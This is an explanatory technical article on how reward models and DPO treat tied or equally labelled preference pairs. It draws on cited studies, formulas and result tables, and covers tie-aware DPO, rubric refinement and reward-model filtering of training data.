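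For translation, a language model with 7 billion parameters produced 32 translations of each sentence. The researchers scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how well a translation matches a human one. They used the best and worst translations as the clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as the near-tie. For summarisation, they trained a model with DPO on existing human comparisons, then took the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as the near-tie. No human labelled any of these pairs as equal.

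The starting model scored 61.6 on BLEURT for Chinese-to-English translation. The table gives each method's best score and the KL divergence at that score. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Where several settings tied for the best score, the table gives the smallest divergence.

| Method | Training pairs | Best BLEURT | KL divergence |
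|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | Clear pairs and near-ties | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| Rao–Kupper version | Clear pairs and near-ties | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Davidson version | Clear pairs and near-ties | 67.1 | 13.3 |

(The table leaves out one run of ordinary DPO that scored 67.7. Its translations were three times as long as the human ones, and other measures of quality collapsed.)

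Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO reduced its 5.5-point gain by half a point, while the tie-aware versions kept the full gain and stayed much closer to the starting model. On French-to-English translation, which had only about 800 pairs of each kind, all four methods' best scores were within 0.2 points of one another.

The summarisation results show the same pattern at some settings. With the DPO penalty parameter at 0.3, the model trained only on clear pairs beat human-written summaries 63.7% of the time, according to an automatic judge. Adding near-ties lowered this to 58.6% and cut the KL divergence from 10.0 to 4.5. The Rao–Kupper version reached 68.0% and the Davidson version 68.8%. At each method's best setting, the order is less clear, with win rates of 71.5% for clear pairs only, 69.5% with near-ties, 68.0% for Rao–Kupper and 71.5% for Davidson. Each win rate comes from 256 summaries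 and has a margin of error of nearly six points, so these last differences could easily be due to chance.

There is a mathematical reason why near-ties hold the model back. In DPO's ideal solution,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the true chance that people prefer $y_w$, and $\beta$ is the penalty parameter. If people split evenly, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the last term is 1, so the two responses keep the same relative probability as in the starting model. Ordinary DPO still treats the recorded winner of a near-tie as a real winner and keeps trying to widen the gap. In the translation experiment, it barely managed to widen the gaps on near-ties, and it widened those on clear pairs less than it did without near-ties.

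Chen and colleagues also swapped the winner and loser in every near-tied pair of summaries. If the recorded winners had been better, ordinary DPO should have done worse after the swap. Its win rate was 58.6% before the swap and 60.9% after, a difference well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the labels on these pairs contained useful information.

A further test in the same paper shows why a large reward gap can mislead. The researchers computed the gaps that the trained models implied for 3,980 new clear pairs and 3,980 new near-ties. For ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, the gaps averaged 8.2 on clear pairs (standard deviation 12.0) and 0.7 on near-ties (standard deviation 13.2). The model therefore strongly favoured one translation in most near-ties, even though BLEURT rated the two as almost equal. With the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation on near-ties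 was 1.3.

Some of those large gaps could reflect real differences that BLEURT missed. But training only on clear contrasts doesn't teach a model to give similar answers similar scores, so a large gap between its scores for a close pair is poor evidence that one answer is better.

### What pretraining contributes

Annotators don't have to teach a reward model about bleach and wool, because it usually starts out as a language model. Its new final layer is typically linear, according to *ToolRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software tool calls. The rest of the network converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, $h(x,y)$, and the new layer takes a weighted sum:

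$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$$

The two carpet answers can differ in $h$ before the reward model trains on any preference labels, because information about bleach helps a language model predict text about cleaning wool. Preference training then has to find weights $w$ that turn such differences into higher or lower scores, though it usually adjusts the rest of the network too. A few thousand comparisons are far too few to teach household chemistry, but they may be enough to teach the model to score harmful advice lower.

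The model has to learn which differences count as quality from the comparisons, not from pretraining, because the same list of numbers also contains information about length, tone and formatting. If a developer filled $w$ with random numbers, the model would still give almost every answer a different score, but the ranking would be meaningless.

A researcher could train two reward models with the same architecture on the same comparisons, starting one from a pretrained language model and the other from random weights. The difference in their accuracy on tied pairs would show how much the finer discrimination depends on pretraining.

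### When every label is the same

If a reward model's only training data are the 1,000 approved answers described earlier, the Bradley–Terry loss has no winners to use, because no answer was preferred to another. If the developer counts every pair as a tie, the loss is lowest when all 1,000 scores are equal. If the developer instead trains the model to predict approval, the model can fit every label by giving all the answers the same very high score. Any ranking that remains comes from the model's starting weights and chance effects during training.

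The runs with 100% ties in Liu, Pan and colleagues' experiment show this failure. Both models ended with a loss of 0.693, the same as predicting 50% for every pair, and neither ranked pairs better than chance. Llama's 34% accuracy is well below chance, perhaps because nearly constant scores often become equal after rounding and then count as errors.

A result from Liu, Ge and Zhu seems to contradict this. They had two large language models look for pairs of equally good responses among the more than 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's dataset. One model found 847 ties and the other 3,553. They then compared DPO using the Rao–Kupper formula with ordinary DPO, and the Rao–Kupper version did best when all the training pairs were ties. They conclude that tied samples improve the learned reward.

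The formula suggests a different explanation. In standard DPO, the model starts as a copy of its reference model, so the gap on every pair is zero. A tie produces no gradient when the gap is zero, so a model trained only on ties should hardly change. Ordinary DPO was trained on the same pairs with the original annotators' choices of winner, which are close to arbitrary when the responses are nearly equal. The Rao–Kupper version probably did better because it hardly changed, while ordinary DPO learned from these noisy labels.

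A reward model can rank approved answers only if it has learned from other contrasts, such as those between approved and rejected answers or comparisons in another dataset. It then applies what it learned to answers that no annotator ranked against each other, so only new judgements of those answers can show whether its ranking is correct.

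## Do reward models rank equally labelled responses correctly?

Reward models nearly always give different scores to responses that people labelled as equal. It is harder to tell whether the higher score goes to the better response, because the labels don't show which one is better.

### Score gaps on tied pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far apart reward models score responses that people consider equal. The researchers used two datasets for which they had each annotator's judgement as well as the combined label. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response, and the researchers treated the difference between an annotator's ratings of two responses as that person's preference.

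They then sorted the pairs by how much the annotators agreed. In an agreed preference, nobody rejected the majority's choice. In an agreed tie, most annotators called the responses equal. In a diverging pair, annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had a strong preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

The table gives results on held-out MultiPref pairs for two large public reward models and two smaller ones that the researchers trained. The predicted probability is the share of people who, according to the Bradley–Terry formula, would choose the higher-scoring response.

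| Reward model | Measure | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Average score gap | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Average predicted probability | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, majority labels | Average predicted probability | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, every annotator's label | Average predicted probability | 0.67 | 0.58 |

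All four models separated the tied responses. The Skywork model was also overconfident about them, judging by the annotators' votes. With four annotators, a majority for "tie" means at least three of them voted "tie". If each of those votes counts as half a vote for each response, neither response can get more than 62.5% of the vote, but the model predicted 76% on average.

None of this shows that a reward model detected the better response. The researchers always subtracted the lower score from the higher one, so the gap couldn't be negative and the probability couldn't fall below 0.5. A scorer that ignored the responses and drew every score at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.1 would produce an average gap of about 3.5, as large as the Nemotron model's gap on ties. It would rank the better response higher half the time.

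The difference between the two columns is more informative, because a random scorer would have the same average gap on ties as on agreed preferences. The Nemotron model's average gap was less than half as large on ties, so its scores reflect something about how much difference people see between two responses. This could be simply because responses with similar wording get similar scores and people also tend to call them equal.

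Gap size did not help identify the pairs on which annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues calculated roughly how often one of these diverging pairs has a smaller gap than a pair on which annotators agree, where guessing would give 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so their gaps were, if anything, slightly larger on diverging pairs.

This matters for equal labels because averaging can turn a disagreement into a tie, as it did in HelpSteer2-Preference. To see what the annotators disagreed about, the researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, drew up a list of ten causes, and then applied it to 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. These were among the most common:

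| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses ran to 356 and 53 words. Some readers prefer the long response and others the short one, so neither order is correct for everyone. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with one another. Still, outright errors explain a minority of the disagreements, which means that many ties produced by averaging labels have no correct order for a reward model to detect.

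A reward model can learn where people disagree if its output can represent disagreement. The researchers trained reward models to predict a mean and a variance for each response. These models predicted annotators' choices about as well as the ordinary ones did, and their scores for identifying diverging pairs rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, both only slightly better than guessing.

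### When equal answers should get equal scores

Responses that people rate as equal can still differ in quality, so a reward model that scores them far apart isn't necessarily wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a subset called Ties, made up of 102 prompts that each have several equally valid answers. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" has an arbitrary preference.

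The Ties score combines two requirements. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose the seven correct colours score between 2.0 and 2.6, and the best wrong answer, "brown", scores 1.1. The margin is 0.9 and the spread is 0.6, so the model meets both requirements. If the score for "red" rose to 3.5, the spread would be 1.5 and the model would fail the second requirement, even though it still ranked every correct answer above "brown".

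The second requirement matters in reinforcement learning because a language model trained with those scores would gain more reward by switching from "indigo" to "red" than from "brown" to "indigo". It could end up answering "red" every time.

Among the models with the best overall results on the benchmark, Ties scores range from 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, to 90.6 for LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter evaluation model. The best model overall, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, scored 81.2.

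Malik and colleagues trained the model with the lowest published Ties score, 31.1. They varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and the number of passes over the data. At a high learning rate, the Ties score fell from 40.3 after one pass to 35.8 after two and 31.1 after three. At a lower rate, it rose from 51.7 to 56.1 and then 58.2. Repeated passes at the high rate may have pushed the scores of equally good answers apart. But the Ties score also falls when a wrong answer outranks a correct one, so these figures don't establish the cause.

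The starting model and the preference data also made a large difference. With the same preference data, reward models scored 54.1 when they started from the pretrained Llama 8B and 76.4 when they started from the version trained to follow instructions. A reward model built on Qwen 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another, and 87.6 with both. Some of these differences could be luck, since the researchers report the best of several training runs for each combination.

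The Skywork model that gave an average of 76% to the higher-scoring response in human ties scored 81.8 on Ties. These results are compatible because Ties limits the spread among correct answers only relative to their margin over wrong ones. A model can therefore pass with large gaps between valid answers if wrong answers score much lower. The MultiPref pairs are also full responses to real requests, so they can differ in many more ways than "red" and "green" do.

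### Judges that can declare a tie

A language model used as a judge can call a tie, but it may do so much less often than people. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,103 comparisons from Search Arena, where users compare chatbots that search the web. Users called 20.5% of the comparisons ties and marked both answers as bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1, judging the same answers, declared a tie in 4.25%, so it must have picked a winner in at least 86% of the comparisons that users left undecided.

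The instructions probably account for part of this. They required GPT-4.1 to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, which is much stricter than a user's feeling that two answers are about equally good. With a different prompt and data, *Diverging Preferences* found that a language-model judge picked a winner in 42.6% of the agreed ties in MultiPref and 51.9% of those in HelpSteer2.

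Judges that rate each response separately have the opposite problem, because they can give different responses the same rating. Malik and colleagues found that language models rating answers from 1 to 10 often gave several candidates the same rating. The reward model in *IRPM* (2026) also uses a limited scale, and it rated both responses the same in 8.2% of pairs. Sampling eight ratings for each response and comparing the averages removed many of these ties. An average of 7.25 against 7.125 breaks a tie, but the gap could easily come from a one-point difference in one of the eight samples.

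The treatment of such ties can also change how models rank. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score generated video, notes that benchmarks usually leave a model's ties out of its accuracy. When it excluded ties too, VisionReward, which tied on 21% of pairs, moved from seventh place to second. Those ties were on pairs that had a correct answer, not on equally good videos, where declining to choose is reasonable.

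### Agreement falls as preferences weaken

To check the order of two tied responses, a researcher needs a more detailed judgement than the original label. One source is the strength of the annotator's preference. For Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, annotators had to choose one of two responses and say how much better it was. Meta's paper reports how often its helpfulness reward model agreed with their choice:

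| Annotator's judgement | Reward model agrees |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Annotators would probably have called the pairs in the bottom row ties if the form had allowed it. They may have been guessing on these pairs, so agreement of 54.7%, though close to chance, doesn't show that the reward model was guessing.

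Let $q$ be the chance that the annotator picked the better response, and $a$ the chance that the reward model did. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

If the annotators were always right, agreement of 54.7% would mean that the reward model was right 54.7% of the time. If they were right 60% of the time, the reward model would have been right about 74% of the time, and if they were right 55% of the time, it would have been right 97% of the time. The same result therefore fits a reward model that is barely better than chance and one that is almost always right. Shared biases make the result even harder to interpret. If both the annotators and the reward model favoured longer responses, they would agree more often without either being right more often.

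### Tests against more detailed judgements

Better evidence could come from having experts judge the tied responses again, or from averaging many people's judgements. A researcher could also use a gold reward, a known scoring function that stands in for true quality. They would turn small differences in this score into ties and check whether a reward model recovers the original order. Few published studies seem to have run such tests on tied pairs. Liu, Pan and colleagues came close by simulating coarse labels from a large reward model's scores, but they reported accuracy on ordinary test pairs, not specifically on tied ones.

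Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated what a whole population would prefer by asking three annotators how many people out of ten would choose each response in 150 pairs from six datasets. They compared the average estimates with the probabilities from a reward model that was popular at the time, based on the DeBERTa language model.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Correlation |
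|---|---|---|
| Prompt has one correct answer | 44 | 0.802 |
| Prompt has several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 |
| Responses differ in substance | 124 | 0.640 |
| Responses are paraphrases | 26 | 0.631 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the probabilities rose in a straight line with the annotators' estimates, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The reward model did worse when a prompt had several correct answers, but not on pairs of paraphrases, which an annotator would be most likely to call ties. This suggests that a reward model's scores can follow slight preferences between nearly equal responses.

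With only 26 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the paraphrase correlation runs from about 0.32 to 0.82. A few pairs that the annotators classed as paraphrases despite an obvious winner could also produce much of the correlation. The "population" preferences were guesses by three people. The reward model had also trained on four of the six datasets, and the correlation was 0.734 across those four but 0.377 across the other two.

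Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to improve the reward model by adding information about likely disagreement. For each training pair, they sampled ten judgements from a large language model and turned them into a margin:

$$m = \frac{|k - 5|}{5}$$

where $k$ is the number of judgements in favour of the first response. If all ten agree, the margin is 1. If they split 7 to 3, it is 0.4, and if they split evenly, it is 0. The reward model then trains on the loss $-\log\sigma(d - m)$, where $d$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. A larger margin pushes the model to leave a larger gap, so unanimous pairs end up further apart than contested ones. On prompts with several correct answers, the correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626, a small change for 106 pairs.

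Answers can also be compared by the facts they include. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 list the facts that a good answer to each search question should contain, about 12.5 on average, and check which ones each chatbot had included. They scored each answer from 0 to 1. When users had called a tie, the difference between the two scores was most often near zero, but only about a third of ties had a difference of 0.07 or less. One fact out of 12.5 is worth 0.08, so in roughly two-thirds of ties, the two answers differed by about one fact or more.

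Many ties therefore conceal a difference in content, though not necessarily in quality, because an answer with an extra fact can be harder to read, and the fact may not interest the user. When users did choose a winner, the fact scores gave the same winner only a little over half the time (the scores could also tie). The study didn't test whether reward models score the more informative of two tied answers higher.

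In some tests, researchers know which response is better because they made the other one worse. *IsoVRBench* does this for video without any human labels. When a weaker generator made one of the two videos, most of the nine reward models usually picked the better one, and in one such category eight of them were right in at least 76% of the pairs they decided. When the videos differed in frame order, accuracy on decided pairs ranged from 43% to 61%. A reward model can evidently prefer one of two videos and still be close to chance at picking the one without the fault.

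*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests finer quality differences between long research reports. Language models scored the reports on a 100-point scale, and people checked the resulting labels. The benchmark includes only pairs scored within 10 points of each other, so a reward model can't do well just by spotting very bad reports. However, every pair still has a recorded winner, and many readers might notice a 10-point difference.

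An expert test on real ties would not need an enormous sample. By Lee's rule of thumb, about 263 pairs with a clear expert verdict would be enough to distinguish a reward model that orders 60% of tied pairs correctly from one that guesses. For a model that is right 55% of the time, it would take about 1,050. The experts would probably call some pairs ties too, so the researchers would have to start with more. Lee warns that dropping ties gives a best-case estimate of how easily people can tell two models apart, and the same would apply here.

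### Why mistakes among the best responses matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best responses matter most for training. A reward model that ranks most responses correctly may still fail on these. Ratings are also least informative for the best responses, because so many share the top grade.

Their argument starts from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

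$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_r$ is the trained model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With a $\beta$ of 0.2 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, responses in the top tenth of scores receive 40% of the probability, and those in the bottom tenth receive 0.4%. The trained model hardly ever produces a low-scoring response, so mistakes in ranking those responses do little harm.

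To make this precise, the researchers measure true quality by rank among the starting model's own responses, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of them. They assume that the reward model gives responses of equal quality the same score, and that its mistakes change which responses get which scores without changing the overall spread of scores. Write $t(u)$ for the true quality of a response with score $u$, and $w(u)$ for the weight that training gives to that score. The trained model's average quality is then

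$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, t(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

This is also its win rate against the starting model. Take one reward model that ranks everything correctly, a second that gets the worse half of the responses in exactly the wrong order, and a third that does the same with the better half. The formula gives these win rates:

| Penalty $\beta$ | KL divergence | All correct | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
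|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

With a strong penalty, the three reward models lead to similar results. As the penalty weakens and the trained model moves further from its starting point, reversing the worse half stops affecting the results, but reversing the better half severely harms them. Training now concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, which after that reversal are only average in quality.

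These are extreme errors, and real reward models don't make mistakes this neatly. They can give different scores to two equally good responses, which the derivation rules out. The exponential weighting doesn't depend on that assumption, though, so it is still a good reason to care about the order of the best responses. (How much harm a mistake does depends on its size. Reversing only the top tenth can't push the average quality below about 0.9 in the last row of the table.)

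### Breaking ties with better rubrics

The experiments in *Chasing the Tail* score responses with a rubric for each prompt instead of an ordinary scalar reward model. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Two very good responses often meet the same criteria and so get the same score.

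To break such ties, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring responses and the current rubric. The model turned the differences it found into new or more precise criteria. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the rubric gained a criterion about the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned. If both answers had earned 8 out of 10 points and the new criterion had a weight of 3, their scores would change from 0.80 each to 0.85 for the answer that mentioned imaging and 0.62 for the other.

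The researchers compared several ways of refining the rubrics, using pairs of "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, pairs of "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and pairs from a more varied set of strong models. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model, on each set of rubrics, then used GPT-4.1 to compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model.

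| Rubrics | General prompts, win rate | Health, win rate | Finance, win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four great, varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

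Rubrics refined with great responses led to better models than rubrics refined with good ones, as the theory predicts. They also delayed the decline in the language model's quality during longer training runs.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final answers, so that its preferences could serve as the gold reward. The win rates therefore show that better rubrics captured more of GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, is a more independent check because its grading criteria come from experts. The score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351, so it is unlikely that the whole gain came from matching GPT-4.1's preferences.

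The researchers also tested the rubrics' rankings directly, which gives a newer counterpart to the Llama 2 figures. The easier comparisons used pairs of responses from the weaker Qwen model, and the harder ones used pairs from the stronger model. The initial rubrics' rankings matched GPT-4.1's on 66.2% of the easier pairs but only 40.3% of the harder ones. After refinement with four great pairs, agreement rose to 68.9% and 49.2%.

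The researchers counted every tied score as a mistake, so accuracy can fall below 50% even when the rubrics do no worse than chance on the pairs they don't tie. If the initial rubrics tied on about 19% of the stronger model's pairs and ordered the rest at random, they would score 40.3%. If the refined rubrics tied on fewer than 2% and still ordered the rest at random, they would score 49.2%. The improvement could therefore come entirely from having fewer ties. The training results are better evidence that the new criteria capture something useful, because breaking ties at random probably wouldn't raise HealthBench scores.

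### Reliable high scores, unreliable order

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about high scores. They find that a reward model is most reliable when its scores are very high or very low, and least reliable in between.

They had a language model write ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and scored the programs with a reward model. They then grouped programs with similar scores and calculated the share of each group that passed the tests. When they repeated the process ten times, this share was more consistent for groups with very high or very low scores. Sampling variation alone would explain some of that. In a group of 100 programs, the share that pass will typically vary by about 5 percentage points between samples if the expected share is 50%,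 but by about 2 points if it is 95%.

The researchers also measured how well a straight line could predict a group's pass rate from its average score. They used $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the line does no better than always guessing the average pass rate. $R^2$ was 0.886 for all the programs, 0.952 when they kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring program for each problem, and 0.454 when they kept only the highest-scoring one.

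These numbers don't require the reward model to be more accurate at the extremes. For a straight line with a slope of 1 and the same amount of noise everywhere,

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{Var}(s) + \sigma^2}$$

where $\text{Var}(s)$ is the variance of the scores and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the noise is just large enough to give an $R^2$ of 0.886. Keeping only scores at the two ends increases their variance, and $R^2$ rises to 0.96. Keeping only the top third reduces the variance, and $R^2$ falls to 0.46. Both are close to the reported figures, although the reward model in this example is equally noisy at every score.

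The finding in *Policy Filtration* is compatible with *Chasing the Tail* because the two papers concern different abilities. *Policy Filtration* is about whether a high score means that a program probably works, while *Chasing the Tail* is about whether the reward model can pick the best of several excellent responses. A reward model can give high scores mostly to working programs without being able to rank the best ones. If 95% of programs with scores above 0.8 pass their tests, a high score is a good sign, but a program that scores 0.95 may be no better than one that scores 0.85. If both pass, the tests can't show which is better either.

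## Why can filtering examples that all carry the same label improve training?

A reward model that ranks good answers only slightly better than chance can still be a useful filter, because the examples the developer keeps only have to be better on average than the ones they discard.

The developer scores every approved example with a reward model, chooses a threshold $\tau$, and trains only on the examples that score at least $\tau$. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss becomes

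$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filtered}} = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r(x_i,y_i) \ge \tau]\,\log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r(x_i,y_i) \ge \tau]}$$

Here $N$ is the number of approved examples, $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an example response, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. All examples above the threshold count equally, whatever their scores, and those below it don't count at all.

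If there are 1,000 approved answers and the threshold $\tau$ is set at the median score, 500 answers remain. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its examples, so if those 500 are better on average than the full set, the model's answers should improve. Developers also filter solutions that have passed a verifier, and some discard preference pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher.

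### How much average quality rises

Suppose that the scores $s$ and the latent quality $q$ of the approved answers are jointly normal, with each measured in standard deviations from its own average, and that the correlation between them is $\rho$. Then

$$q = \rho s + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ averages zero and is independent of the score. Keeping the top fraction $p$ means keeping the answers with $s$ above some cutoff $c$. Their average score is $\varphi(c)/p$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density (the height of the bell curve), so their average quality is

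$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s > c] = \rho\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{p}$$

If the correlation is 0.25 and the developer keeps half the data, the cutoff is 0 and the density there is 0.399. Average quality then rises by $0.25 \times 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.20$ standard deviations.

A correlation of 0.25 is weak. It means the reward model orders two randomly chosen answers correctly 58% of the time. Of the 500 answers it selects, about 290 belong to the better half and 210 to the worse half. The average quality of the selected answers still rises because the better answers outnumber the worse ones.

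| Share kept | Gain if correlation is 0.25 | Gain if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Each successive halving of the data adds less. With a correlation of 0.25, the first halving gains 0.20 standard deviations, the second another 0.12, and the third another 0.09.

These are standard deviations of quality among the approved answers, so an improvement of 0.20 is tiny if the answers are all nearly equal. Approved answers are also harder for the reward model to tell apart, because the ones annotators rejected were probably the easiest to recognise as bad. If annotators had removed exactly the worse half of all the answers, a correlation of 0.39 across the whole set would fall to 0.25 among the approved ones. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs therefore tends to overstate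 how well it can filter approved data.

The formula also applies to any other feature that correlates with the scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.25 with quality and 0.5 with length, keeping the top-scoring half raises average quality by 0.20 standard deviations and average length by 0.40.

### What discarding examples costs

Filtering leaves a model with fewer examples to learn from. Random subsets show the effect of having less data, since they leave average quality roughly unchanged. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports experiments with Llama 2 models trained on 5%, 10% or 15% of two instruction datasets. Random subsets often did worse than the full data, especially the smallest ones. Subsets of the same size chosen by the paper's method, which uses training gradients instead of a reward model, matched or beat the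 full data in many settings. Good selection can evidently make up for losing most of the examples.

Filtering out too many examples can hurt performance, though. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of selecting preference pairs by how far apart the two responses scored. The results barely differed until the researchers discarded the vast majority of the pairs. Performance fell sharply on both benchmarks when they kept only the 10% with the largest differences.

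The best threshold may also depend on how much data there is. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on growing subsets of filtered data. Performance rose, then fell, then rose again. The paper attributes the first rise to the best examples, the fall to weaker ones, and the recovery to having enough data for quantity to compensate. A developer who tested only one size could conclude either that adding data helps or that it hurts. The filters, a large language model and a cheaper classifier, beat random selection at most sizes.

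Filtering can also reduce variety. A reward model might score friendly advice higher than short pieces of code, even if both are equally good for their purpose. A single score threshold would then remove most of the code.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, found losses of this kind. They sampled about 100,000 examples from each of two public fine-tuning datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk, and kept the roughly 80,000 that had an "excellent" prompt and a high response score, which for single exchanges meant above the median. A Llama model trained on these did better overall than one trained on the Tulu sample but worse than one trained on the SmolTalk sample. Compared with the Tulu model, it was slightly better at school mathematics (66.6% against 65.9%), more than two points worse at following instructions, and much worse at writing code.

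The researchers did not hold the number of examples or the mix of sources constant, so the filter may not be responsible for all of this. A smaller model trained on the same selection got better at following instructions but tended to lag on code. The final selection was based on task type as well as quality. It matched or beat both original datasets on key benchmarks, with 14% fewer examples than Tulu.

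Filtering for variety can help as much as filtering for quality. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) tested two filters, one that used GPT-4o-mini to judge the examples and one that ignored quality and accepted a new instruction only if it was different enough from those already selected. Both beat random sampling. The model trained on 4,000 examples from the quality filter had a length-adjusted win rate of 42.64%, and the one trained on 8,000 from the variety filter had 42.43%. The quality filter needed half as many examples, but a filtered subset can beat a random one for reasons other than better answers.

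### Filtered DPO

Every DPO pair has a response labeled "chosen", but the label means only that the response is better than the one alternative in the pair. If the language model already writes better responses than the chosen one, training on the pair can make the model worse. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) proposed and tested removing such pairs.

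Their algorithm trains a reward model on the preference data, then repeats four steps for each pass over the data:

1. The language model writes its own response to every prompt.
2. The reward model scores this response and the chosen response from the dataset.
3. If the language model's response has the higher score, the algorithm discards the pair permanently.
4. The language model trains on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO.

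Suppose a chosen response scores 0.4. The algorithm keeps the pair if the language model's response scores 0.1 on the first pass, but drops it if a later response scores 0.6. The threshold rises as the language model improves. The algorithm only compares responses to the same prompt, so it avoids the problem of comparing scores across prompts.

The researchers used a public reward model as the gold reward and trained a separate, smaller reward model to do the filtering. To build a low-quality dataset, they had the language model write two responses to each prompt and used the one with the higher gold reward as the chosen response. For a high-quality dataset, the model wrote 16 responses, and they used the best as the chosen response and one of the others as the rejected response. On an equal mixture of the two datasets, filtered DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on the high-quality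 data.

That mixture contains two levels of quality by design. The low-quality dataset is the better test because all its responses came from the same process, with no recorded division into better and worse examples. Filtering still improved performance by 4.10%, with a standard error of 1.87%. Morimura and colleagues conclude that the method detects subtle differences even in "uniformly labeled datasets". The gain can't come from removing reversed labels, because the gold reward determined the winner in every pair.

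The responses treated as uniform varied a lot in gold reward. The chosen ones averaged −2.15 and the rejected ones −3.18. If scores for a single prompt follow a bell curve, this gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 among all responses and about 0.75 among the chosen ones. For comparison, the chosen responses in the high-quality dataset averaged only 1.2 points higher than those in the low-quality one.

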